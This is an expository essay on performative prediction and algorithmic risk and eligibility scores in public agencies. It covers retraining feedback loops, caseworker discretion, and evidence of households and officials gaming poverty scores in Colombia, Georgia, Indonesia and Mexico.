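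Retraining a model on the results of its self-defeating predictions can move help away from the people it helps most. Suppose 50% of families in one group and 40% in another would come to harm without visits. Visits work well for the first group, with a response coefficient of −0.8, and poorly for the second, with one of −0.2. The stable scores are then 0.28 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. The first group gets fewer visits because successful visits have lowered its score, even though it would be in more danger without them.

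In fraud detection, a score can produce the results it predicts even if claimants behave no differently, because the agency's checks produce the labels. Suppose two districts both have errors in 10% of their claims. The agency counts unchecked claims as correct, and checks a share of each district's claims equal to ten times the district's score. If the first model happens to score one district 0.08 and the other 0.02, staff check 80% of claims in the first and 20% in the second. They find errors in 8% and 2% of all claims, as the model predicted. Retraining on these results gives the same scores, and the model looks perfectly calibrated, although the fourfold difference comes entirely from how many claims staff checked in each district.

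Here the agency could solve the problem by training only on the claims it checked, since 10% of those are wrong in both districts, but that doesn't always work. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on selected cases can lead as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even when nobody reacts to the predictions. Their proof uses a small example that can be described in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay, but the model has only one setting, and raising the predicted chance of repayment for a tenth of applicants lowers it for the rest. The lender accepts only that tenth, and they all repay. Retraining therefore pushes the setting to its limit, where the model gives the other nine tenths the lowest predicted chance of repayment it can.

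Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming the worst plausible outcome for each case whose label is missing. This limits how far the retrained model can be from the right one, and the limit tightens as the lender learns more outcomes. But someone has to estimate a believable range of outcomes for the unlabelled cases, which is hard to do from records of cases with known outcomes.

### Gaming as a special case

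Strategic classification fits this framework if D(θ) is defined as the data that results when everyone starts with their true data and makes their best response to the published rule. The performatively optimal rule is then the one that makes the fewest mistakes after people respond, which is what the agency wanted in the poverty benefit example.

Perdomo and colleagues' framework also covers an agency that doesn't foresee the gaming and simply keeps retraining. In that example there were ten households at every score, those truly at 47 or below were eligible, and each household could take up to ten false points off its score. Suppose a later survey reveals who was really eligible, and the agency moves the cutoff only if a different one would have produced fewer mistakes on the scores it saw.

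With the cutoff at 47, 110 households report a score of 47, and 100 of them are ineligible. A cutoff of 46 would have excluded all 110, wrongly rejecting 10 households instead of wrongly accepting 100, so the agency lowers it. Households then aim for 46, and the agency keeps lowering the cutoff one point at a time for the same reason until it reaches 42. Of the 110 households now at the cutoff, 60 are eligible and 50 are not. Excluding them would cause 60 mistakes instead of 50, so the agency stops.

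The cutoff of 42 is stable but results in 50 wrongful admissions every time, whereas the optimal cutoff of 37 results in none. An agency that began at 37 would have no reason to change its cutoff, but one that starts at 47 and retrains never reaches 37. Perdomo and colleagues gave the first conditions under which retraining ends close to the best rule despite gaming. Those conditions require people to respond gradually, and people who can win or lose a whole benefit at a cutoff don't.

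### Calibrated and uninformative

Calibration is a natural requirement for a score, and the stable score in the visits example meets it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes respond to them. The predictions can also be calibrated within many subgroups at once. Perdomo assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not people's features, so the result does not cover gaming.

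Such predictions can still be useless. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single prediction matches the resulting rate, since 0.50 leads to a rate of 0.51 and anything slightly higher leads to a rate of about 0.49. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.50 and a slightly higher number is right on average, because the event happens half the time, even if the forecaster knows nothing that distinguishes one person from another.

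These predictions are nearly calibrated, and no other model would fit the resulting data better. They also explain none of the variance, because they are practically the same for everybody while only half the people experience the event. Their squared loss is 0.25, about the worst available. If the forecaster predicted 0 for everybody, the event would happen 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01.

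The construction shows that calibration can't reveal whether an agency is using its influence well. It is an extreme case, because outcomes follow the prediction almost exactly, so it isn't evidence that calibrated scores are usually uninformative. Low loss can't reveal whether influence is used well either, because predicting 1 for everybody in Perdomo's example makes the event happen 99% of the time and again gives a loss of 0.01. If the event were a child's removal from home, a model that led to almost no removals and one that led to removal in almost every case would score equally well on squared loss.

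### Learning from people who have already reacted

Agencies often try a model in one place before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model will work for everyone else after it has learned from people who reacted to its predictions. Their example is a job centre in Bavaria that predicts who will stay unemployed and sends the people at highest risk on training courses. If the courses work, the model is retrained on the records of people whose prospects its own predictions helped to improve.

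In the worst case they analyse, people in the trial respond to the predictions in ways that make them come true, but people elsewhere respond in ways that make them wrong. The model then performs better in the trial than it will elsewhere. More generally, the more an agency's predictions change the lives of the people in its data, the weaker the guarantees those data can support about anyone else.

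Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. In one sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later. Treating those changes as reactions to a model, they calculate with 95% confidence that a retrained model's error in the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30. Ordinary sampling uncertainty accounts for only 0.01 of that, and the reactions account for the other 0.29. They measure error as log loss, which is 0.69 for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. A bound of 0.30 is therefore large, especially since only 3% of the sample had changed.

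In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated sending between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 job seekers on courses, and assumed that everyone who went found work. The guarantee on the model's error weakened as that share rose. Both results are upper limits on how wrong a model could be, so the actual errors might be much smaller. The figures also don't show how job seekers respond to real predictions, because the researchers had no record of any.

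### What if nobody has measured the response?

The theorem about retraining applies only if outcomes respond weakly and smoothly to the model. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call such restrictions "patently false in practice", although Perdomo helped introduce them. Agencies tend to act at cutoffs, so a one-point difference in score can change what happens to a family. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which schools step in to help.

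When an agency's response jumps at a threshold, there may be no stable model. Suppose an agency visits every family in a group if their shared score is at least 0.5 and none otherwise, and that a visit always prevents harm that would otherwise be certain. If the score is at least 0.5, no family is harmed, so retraining gives a score of 0. The agency then visits no one and every family is harmed, so retraining gives a score of 1. The score keeps alternating between 0 and 1 with each retraining, as in an example Perdomo and colleagues gave in 2020.

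Farina and Perdomo propose that the agency choose at random among several models. They prove that some such mixture is always stable, whether or not people's behaviour changes smoothly with the model. A mixture is stable if no single model would do better on the data it produces. The agency can find one without knowing in advance how people will respond, by using standard learning methods that update the model after each new result. Farina and Perdomo's later method needs far fewer trial models, roughly in proportion to the number of settings in the model.

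Randomising the score meets the mathematical objection, but an agency might not want the result. In the example, one stable mixture uses a score of 0.5 half the time and a score just below 0.5 the other half, so half the families get a visit and the other half come to harm. Always using 0.5 would have protected every family, and the squared loss is about 0.25 either way. A public agency would also have to explain to a family why a random draw decided whether they got help.

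Another reply is that agencies can measure the response as they retrain. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to do this if outcomes respond in proportion to the prediction. In the visits example, the first three scores were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. Dividing the second change (+0.10) by the first (−0.20) gives the response coefficient, −0.5. The agency can then calculate that 40% of families would come to harm without visits, and move directly to the stable score of 0.267.

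The calculation works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession had raised the underlying rate of harm from 40% to 45% before the second round, the third score would have been 0.35, and the agency would have calculated a coefficient of −0.75. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when conditions change between rounds, unless one knows something about how they change. It also fails if the labels are wrong. In the fraud example, the two districts' scores never change, so there is no change to divide by, and an agency would need random checks to discover that anything was wrong.

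So the theorists have a better answer to the objection that they assume a smooth response than to the objection that agencies don't know what the response is. An agency can retrain a model without knowing the response, but it needs that knowledge to judge whether retraining has led to a good result. It would at least have to keep records of its predictions, what it did about them and what happened next, and Rodemann and colleagues say that such records are usually unavailable.

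## Two views of staff discretion: correcting the score or working around it

In most of the examples so far, the agency acted on its score automatically. Real agencies usually have a worker review the score before they act on it. One view is that this worker is a safeguard who notices what the model missed. Another is that a compulsory score changes the worker's job, and workers either follow the score or find ways around it.

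### How front-line workers cope with rules

Both views owe a lot to the political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence and can greatly affect people's lives. He wrote mainly about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, but the description also fits benefits officers and child protection screeners. These workers rarely have enough time or information to treat each case on its merits. A police officer breaking up a bar fight, for example, may arrest both people because he can't find out who started it. To get through the work, staff develop routines and simpler ways of seeing their cases.

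In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He also thought agencies could not eliminate discretion, the freedom to use one's own judgement in applying a policy. Many situations are too complicated for written instructions, and the public wants officials to respond to unusual circumstances as well as be impartial. Adding rules may not help either. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could consistently apply only the most basic ones.

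One of Lipsky's cases shows what happened when managers tried to limit discretion. American veterans' hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients, except for services such as blood tests before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have got round this by listing patients who needed treatment but not a bed as awaiting admission. Few of those patients were ever admitted. When the rules changed to allow outpatient care, one hospital's new programme took 148 patients in five months. Of these, 51 came straight from the admission list, which shrank from 122 to 73.

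The other case is from Boston, where in 1968 the housing authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many staff disliked sending people where they didn't want to live, and were especially protective of the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Some project managers didn't report their vacancies, and the plan failed.

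The doctors and the housing staff both used the paperwork to get around a rule. The doctors apparently did it to treat sick people, while the housing staff did it to preserve a preference that the rule was supposed to end. So we can't tell whether clients are better or worse off just from evidence that workers are getting around a score.

### What a worker can add to a score

The argument for overrides is that workers know relevant things the score doesn't capture. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) list several factors that workers in a Colorado county considered but the county's score left out, including how far to trust the person making the report, whether the family was already getting help, and which adults a child was staying with. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) makes a similar case for college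 advisers, who can ask students questions and act on answers that aren't available to any model.

Suppose 100 reports have a score that implies a 20% risk of serious harm, so 20 of the children will come to harm. A worker notices that in some of these families a parent has recently stopped taking psychiatric medication, which the model's data don't include. This sign is present in 60% of the harmful cases (12 of 20) and 20% of the others (16 of 80). The risk is therefore 12 in 28, or about 43%, among families with the sign, and 8 in 72, or about 11%, among those without it.

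Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a risk of 3 in 7, or 43%.

If the agency investigates only when the risk is at least 30%, it would close all 100 reports based on the score alone. A worker who uses the sign investigates 28 families and reaches 12 of the 20 children in danger. The other 16 investigations are needless.

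Now suppose the model does have access to pharmacy records, and 100 families who all show the sign have a score of 20% that already reflects it. Without the sign, the model would have put their risk at about 8%. A worker who doesn't know that the score includes the sign triples the odds a second time and arrives at 43%. The worker then investigates all 100 families and finds nothing in 80 of them, although the agency's policy was to investigate none.

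The overlap is often partial. Parents who stop taking medication may also have more past referrals, which the score counts. The sign might then be three times as common in harmful cases as in other cases overall, but only one and a half times as common among families with the same score. The correct risk would be about 27%, below the agency's threshold. To estimate this, a worker needs some idea of how much of the sign's information is already in the score, and some of the Colorado workers said they didn't know which records went into the scores they used. *Discretion in the Loop* also cites research showing that people with extra information often misjudge when to override and when to defer.

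The sign helps only if somebody has time to look for it, which Lipsky's account of the job puts in doubt. Lipsky describes stereotypes as inaccurate mental shortcuts that workers nevertheless believe in. Suppose a family's risk is 20% given its score, and a hurried worker treats its neighbourhood as a sign that triples the odds. If, among families with the same score, that neighbourhood is no more common in harmful cases than in others, the worker will believe the risk is 43% when it is still 20%.

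A score might ease this problem by saving time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) models a child protection worker who sees only an imprecise signal of a child's risk. Children come to harm when the worker underestimates that risk. The tool makes the signal more precise, perhaps because staff spend less time searching through files and more time thinking. In the model this reduces harm, especially in groups where risk varies widely from child to child. But the model assumes that workers make the best assessment they can from what they see, and people who hold the second view doubt that a compulsory tool leaves workers free to do so.

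### Staff as suppliers of data

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) defines discretion as a combination of professional expertise, value judgements and heuristics, the rules of thumb that people learn from experience. Over eight months, one of the researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. The paper concludes that a tool which demands certain data and then dictates the result turns caseworkers into "data brokers", who collect information about children and feed it to the algorithm. It describes gaming the inputs to the foster care needs assessment, which also set payments, as caseworkers' only way to regain agency.

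Most economists would expect false entries because money depends on the answers, but Saxena and colleagues put much of the blame on the lack of any legitimate way to disagree with the result. If they are right, letting workers override the result openly should lead them to answer more honestly, whereas if money is the main cause, foster parents will start pressing for overrides instead.

A second tool at the agency screened foster children over ten for the risk of sex trafficking. Staff had to refer a child to a specialist team if the form showed three "at-risk" signs or one more serious sign. One case manager described a teenage girl with a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues looking at the form wondered whether he was a pimp. A referral would have replaced a case manager the girl trusted with a new one. Workers who followed the rule faithfully also passed its mistakes on to the specialist team,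 where a supervisor complained of an influx of cases that didn't need to be there.

Staff gave very little attention to a third tool, which rated the quality of a child's placement. At 35 of the 40 meetings where they had to use it, they filled it in towards the end to meet the requirement. One supervisor let the consultants who ran the meetings "score it however they like".

But the same staff liked a fourth tool, Seven Essential Ingredients, in which a team discusses and scores seven aspects of how a child and the carers are coping. Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed valued the open discussion it allowed. The agency's leaders had resisted combining the seven scores into one index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single number. The contrast supports the view that workers object more to losing control than to scoring itself. But staff may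 also have liked this tool because the agency had developed it itself and trained them in the ideas behind it, or because no payment or referral followed automatically from the scores.

### Following the number, or following it selectively

People who worry about compulsory scores also expect some workers to give in to them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other good evidence contradicts it. According to *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), researchers have found it in aviation and health care. The article contrasts it with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports a conclusion one already prefers. It finds that street-level bureaucrats trust an AI recommendation when it confirms their professional judgement. A worker who goes along with a score may therefore be following their own judgement rather than deferring to the score.

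In one experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise is called selective adherence. Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern in a later experiment, but it took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made them more cautious.

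Selective adherence could make decisions unfair even if the score is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a score flags 100 families in each of two groups for investigation, and workers investigate 90 of the flagged families in one group but only 60 in the other. An agency that checked only its model for bias would miss this difference.

### Four responses and the traces they leave

Eiermann and colleagues draw on earlier research to distinguish four ways staff can respond to a score, including one they call symbolic compliance. Each response should leave different traces in an agency's records.

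| Response | What the worker does | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Treats the recommendation as the decision | Decisions change abruptly at the cutoff, and change again when the agency revises the model |
| Compensation | Uses other knowledge to adjust for the score's faults | Overrides are concentrated in cases with facts the score lacks, such as help already in place |
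| Token compliance | Completes the tool because the rules require it | Staff open the score after deciding, and decisions look much as they did before the tool arrived |
| Resistance | Delays or avoids the tool, or discourages others from using it | Scores are late or missing, more so in some teams than in others |

Altering an entry can belong to more than one row, because edits that look identical in the file can have different motives. A worker is compensating when they change an answer to make up for a known fault in the formula, and resisting when they change it to keep the tool from influencing the decision.

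The same people can also defer to scores in some cases and depart from them in others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges in Virginia, who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences, which suggests some deference. But the judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. They may not have thought the predictions were wrong, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes the crime less blameworthy.

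Agencies often have a simpler measure, the rate at which staff agree with the score, but it does little to show whether staff are correcting the score or working around it. Suppose the score recommends investigating 200 of 1,000 reports and closing the other 800. Workers who investigated 200 reports at random would, on average, agree with the score on 40 investigations and 640 closures, an agreement rate of 68%.

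Three hypothetical offices handle the same 1,000 reports. In the first, workers follow the score in all but 75 cases, so they agree with it 92.5% of the time. In the second, workers decide before opening the score and never change their decisions. They also agree with it 92.5% of the time, because 850 of the reports are so clear that anybody would reach the decision the score indicates, and the workers happen to agree with it on half of the remaining 150. In the third, workers decide first and then adjust the entries until the score matches, so they agree with it 100% of the time although it has no influence on their decisions. Eiermann and colleagues describe workers who behaved like those in the second office. When their decision matched the score, they noted the match and moved on.

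An agency could tell the first two offices apart by having workers record a provisional decision before they see the score, then counting how many they change. It could also withhold the score in cases chosen at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a trial of this kind by Imai and colleagues, in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Larger effects can still cancel out if some judges become stricter and others more lenient. To detect the third office, an agency would have to keep every version of the entries and the score each one produced.

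A low agreement rate is just as ambiguous. The worker who used the medication sign correctly and the one who counted it twice both overrode the score, and both could give the same reason. Agencies could tell the two apart only by what later happened to the children, which they often don't find out for the reports they close.

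## Do applicants and local officials alter the data behind eligibility scores?

The cutoff of 47 in the invented poverty benefit came from the first version of the Sisbén, Colombia's poverty score. Municipalities interviewed households for it between 1994 and 2003, and urban families that scored 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, searched about 18 million individual records for the bunching that theories of gaming predict, and found it at 47.

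### Colombia's formula reaches the town halls

The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that computed the scores, but municipal staff ran the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, the distribution of scores shows no clear break at the eligibility cutoff of 47. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap widened in later years.

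Mayors seem to have used the register to win votes even before they had the formula. Many Colombians believed at first that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. As people learned that they needed a low score, the election spikes faded and the break at 47 appeared.

Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers to test whether people had cheated by simply entering a lower total. Most of the recorded scores matched, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47, so somebody had altered or invented the answers themselves. There were few exceptions, but four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the cutoff.

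Camacho and Conover then looked for families whose results on all four parts of the score (housing, utilities, education and demographics) exactly matched those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. They identified about 415,000 people in the places and months where such matches were most common. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of respondents to a national survey in 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Applicants are unlikely to have arranged this by themselves, because their files all listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

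The 97% figure probably overstates the cheating in this group slightly, because very poor families in similar houses can honestly give the same answers, so any search for matching answers will find many poor people. But many of the suspicious scores lay between 35 and 47, where someone would put them if they wanted families to qualify without looking destitute.

### Testing for a crowd at the cutoff

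A histogram can look lopsided by chance, so researchers need a formal test. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, explains the idea with the example of a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug to those in room A and a placebo to those in room B. If the patients find out, room A becomes crowded.

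A researcher using the density test to measure the crowding first counts the cases in narrow bands of the score, with no band straddling the cutoff. The researcher then fits a separate smooth line to the counts on each side, giving the most weight to the bands nearest the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff. Suppose the left line is at 120 families per point there and the right line is at 80. The test uses the difference in logarithms, ln 120 − ln 80, or about 0.41. If the standard error is 0.10, the gap is about four standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance.

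The test can miss manipulation that moves scores in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides who must go to summer school. They fail some pupils who would benefit from it and pass an equal number whom it would harm, so scores don't bunch on either side of the pass mark. The test also covers only scores near the cutoff, and 45,000 invented scores of 31 would not add to the cluster at 47.

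A test may find "no significant break" just because there were too few cases to detect one. Fitzgerald (2024) reanalysed 45 such tests using data from 36 publications. For more than 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% upward jump in the number of cases at the cutoff.

### Could the Colombian break be innocent?

Colombia had a deep recession in 1999, so more families really did become poor. Municipalities might also have got better at finding poor neighbourhoods. Either change would lower scores, but neither would make them stop at exactly 47.

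Camacho and Conover checked this by applying the Sisbén formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people gained nothing by looking poor. The 1993 survey is an especially good comparison because it was the government's pilot for the Sisbén and used almost the same wording. None of the survey scores show a break at 47. By 2003 the official scores had shifted towards poverty, while the survey scores had moved slightly the other way.

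Camacho and Conover also tested whether politics was behind the break. If mayors had scores lowered to win votes, the break should be larger where elections were more competitive, because an extra vote was worth more there. They measured competition as one minus the winner's lead, so a mayor who won by 60% to 40% faced competition of 0.80, and one who won by 51% to 49% faced 0.98. They used the previous election's result, since the cheating might have affected the current one, and compared each municipality with itself over time.

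In the six months before an election, competition one standard deviation higher (a lead about 18 points narrower) was associated with a break 0.18 standard deviations larger. The effect is modest, but the timing is more persuasive, because the relationship does not appear in the preceding six months or in the same six months of the year before. Breaks were also slightly smaller in towns with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, though these towns may differ from the others in other ways.

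Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, so they would have been helping their party or their own later campaigns. Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that about three million people had their scores changed. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and the cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been in real need that the formula missed. Lowering their scores would then have corrected an error, but the people whose scores were lowered through political connections were not necessarily those most in need.

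### Georgian households ask to be scored again

If anyone manipulated the scores in Georgia, it was households. The country's Targeted Social Assistance programme pays cash according to a proxy means test with scores that run past 100,000. Under the rates from January 2019, the monthly payment for each household member drops by 10 lari at a score of 57,000 and by another 10 at 60,000. At 65,000 the remaining 30 lari ends, although a separate payment for each child continues. A family of four that scores just above 65,000 instead of just below loses 120 lari a month, or about $42.

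Interviewers from the national Social Service Agency collect the answers. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request another interview after a year. In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) had the records of every interview from April 2015 to June 2019, so they could compare each household's first score with its last.

The first scores are distributed smoothly across all three cutoffs. The last scores bunch just below 65,000, and a newer version of the density test, from *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018), confirms the break. The last scores show no break at 57,000 or 60,000, where less money was at stake. About 10% of households just below 65,000 had asked for another interview, and the share was 20 percentage points higher just above it. Reassessments that the agency started, for instance after a birth, show no such difference.

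A household could respond like this without knowing the formula or even the cutoff, since it only had to notice a small payment. Economists would expect a strong response at the cutoff anyway. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes a notch, where the payoff jumps, from a kink, where only the rate changes, as at the edge of a tax bracket. A family just above a notch can gain a lot from a very small change in its score.

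Researchers can also estimate how many households moved, usually by fitting a curve to the scores well away from the cutoff and extending it across the affected stretch. If the curve predicts 1,000 households there and only 870 remain, 13% are missing. McConnell and Millán-Quijano find roughly this share missing just above 65,000. They get 11% when they use the first-interview scores instead of a fitted curve, and 12% from the jump in successful requests. The three estimates are similar, but they don't show why the households moved.

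Poorer and more rural households responded most. Households that asked for a new interview because they were above the cutoff were 24% more likely than the average household in the sample to own livestock and 39% more likely to have a cattle shed or granary. They were also more likely to be in the bottom two thirds of the sample by earnings.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano then compared households that asked to be reassessed with those the agency chose to reassess. Between interviews, reported livestock fell more among the households that had asked, but land and buildings showed no such difference. A household can hide animals at a neighbour's during an interview, which it can't do with land or buildings. But some families may have sold their animals, and the records don't distinguish sold animals from hidden ones.

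The study's weak point is that it treats a request for reassessment as an attempt at manipulation. Honest households would also make requests if interviewers sometimes overstated what they owned by mistake. A household wrongly scored at 66,000 would have much more reason to complain than one wrongly scored at 64,000, because a small correction would not change the second household's payment. Honest complaints alone would therefore produce a jump in requests at 65,000 and some bunching below it. About half of the requests led to a higher payment, even though interviewers used a checklist to judge whether each household's information was reliable, and households they judged unreliable lost their benefits for at least a year.

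McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation cost about 109,000 lari a month, or 25% of the initial spending on households that first scored between 65,000 and 70,000. They call this a conservative lower bound, partly because it leaves out lost tax revenue. But it could also be too high, because it counts corrections of real mistakes as manipulation. The 25% is also measured against a small base rather than the programme's whole budget. These households initially received only the payments for children, about 91 lari each.

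### Indonesians keep buying televisions

A formula that counts televisions against a family works like a tax on televisions. Families might go without one, which would be worse than a few false answers. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) used a nationwide experiment in Indonesia to test whether families respond this way.

In a 2015 census, the Indonesian government interviewed 25 million households to decide who would get benefits. The researchers arranged for the form to include a question about flat-screen televisions in some of the 34 provinces, chosen at random, and about the number of rooms in the others. They separately randomised whether the form included a question about mobile phone SIM cards or one about modern toilets. The government kept its formula secret and never used the new questions in it. But officials had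 explained at village meetings that the census would help determine who got benefits, so families had good reason to think all their answers counted.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 290,000 households what they owned. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported one was 1.7 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 15% from a base of 11%. A year after that, the difference had disappeared. Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards never changed detectably.

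The researchers also had sales figures from retailers. If 15% of televisions had really disappeared from homes within six months, sales in those provinces would have had to fall by 61%, but the figures rule out a fall of more than about 4%. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96% of the decline came from families temporarily not telling interviewers about televisions they owned.

People may have hidden televisions because these seemed to matter most for eligibility. When the researchers added each item to a reconstruction of the government's model, denying having a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. People may also have chosen televisions because they are easy to hide. An interviewer who walks through the house will see the rooms and the toilet, but a television can go under a tarpaulin.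 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment also leaves open how much people lied in the benefits census itself. They under-reported televisions in a survey that had nothing to do with benefits, so the experiment measured a habit of concealment that carried over from one set of interviewers to another. The effect on reporting is also somewhat fragile. Without controls for what people in each area had owned earlier, it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing four items at once. The sales result is more robust, as none of the researchers' methods found a drop. It is evidence against the fear that families will put off useful purchases to keep their scores down, at least where the formula is secret and over the year and a half that the sales data cover.

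### Mexicans claim toilets they don't have

Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families whose children attended school and whose members went to the clinic. When it expanded in the cities in 2002, applicants went to a registration desk and described their homes. Officials calculated a poverty index from the answers and visited the applicants who seemed eligible. Researchers could then compare what these applicants had said with what the officials saw.

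Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, found that applicants lied about what they had, both understating and overstating it. The economist Chris Blattman quotes some of the misreporting rates in a blog post, *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of*.

| Owned it but denied it | | Lacked it but claimed it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
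| Gas boiler | 73% | Tap water | 32% |
| Phone | 73% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Refrigerator | 12% |

Applicants who falsely denied owning a car were presumably trying to qualify. Those who falsely claimed to have a toilet were making it harder to qualify, which Martinelli and Parker attribute to embarrassment. According to the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, a summary of a talk they gave, the most over-reported items were things that most people in poor urban neighbourhoods had. Applicants who stood to gain more money hid more and exaggerated less, as one would expect if they were weighing embarrassment against money. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026) offer some support from another setting in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, where they find that benefit recipients are less likely to conceal their benefits in surveys when more people around them also receive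 benefits.

Theories of gaming don't account for applicants who lie to look richer, but this may do more harm than lying to look poorer. Martinelli (2009), in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*, points out that a home visit can correct the record when an applicant hides a car. But a family that falsely claimed, out of pride, to have a toilet and was found ineligible at the desk got no visit, so nobody found the mistake.

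Officials visited only applicants who had passed at the desk, so selective labels distort the rates in the table. Suppose 100 car owners apply, and 40 of them deny having a car and pass. Of the 60 who admit it, only 8 are poor enough in other ways to pass. Officials then visit 48 car owners and find that 40 of them, or 83%, had lied, although only 40% of all the owners did. For toilets the bias goes the other way, because people who falsely claimed to have one were less likely to get a visit. The true rate of false claims is therefore probably above 39%.

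Some of the wrong answers must also be honest mistakes. In a guest post on a World Bank blog, Silverio Murillo compared what husbands and wives said about the same home. In more than a fifth of households, one spouse reported a refrigerator and the other did not. Such mistakes might account for the 12% of Mexican applicants who wrongly claimed a refrigerator, but they are unlikely to explain the wrong answers about cars.

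### Who knew the rule and who held the pen

| | Who knew the rule | Who recorded the answers | What could be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Municipal officials, from 1997 | Municipal staff | Very little from outside, as municipalities processed their own interviews |
| Georgia | Households knew at least what they were paid | Interviewers from a national agency | Land and buildings, but not animals kept elsewhere |
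| Indonesia | A few officials knew the formula, and everybody saw the questions | The national statistics agency | Rooms and toilets, but not hidden televisions |
| Mexico | Applicants knew that their answers counted | Staff at a desk, on the applicant's word | Most possessions, but only for those who passed |

Officials who had the formula and controlled the records could set families' scores as they wished, thousands at a time. Households mostly lied about things that were obvious signs of wealth and easy to move or hide. They didn't need the formula for that, so keeping it secret would not have stopped them, though it may have kept them from aiming at a precise score.

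The four programmes also differed in what they paid, how honest local government was and many other ways, so the table can't show how much each column matters. An experiment in Kenya varied what people knew about the rule, but nobody in these four countries varied who recorded the answers. A government could test this by sending outside interviewers to half its municipalities, chosen at random, and local staff to the rest. It could release the formula in half of each group. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of households in all four groups without warning, whatever their scores. The difference between the recorded answers and what the inspectors saw would measure the manipulation, and comparing the groups would show how much of it came from local staff and how much from knowing the formula.

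Until somebody does this, searching for duplicate answers is a simple safeguard. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed Colombia's problem, because the altered answers did add up to the recorded scores. But a search for duplicates catches only careless cheats. The 415,000 suspicious records are at most one in seven of the three million people whose scores Camacho and Conover think somebody changed.

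### Families who stay away

A family that avoids an agency has no score to test, so none of these methods would detect it. That includes the parents Virginia Eubanks worried about, who give up food stamps for fear of a child welfare score. A mother might also see a doctor but keep quiet about her depression, which wouldn't cause bunching because she isn't aiming at a cutoff and probably doesn't know one exists.

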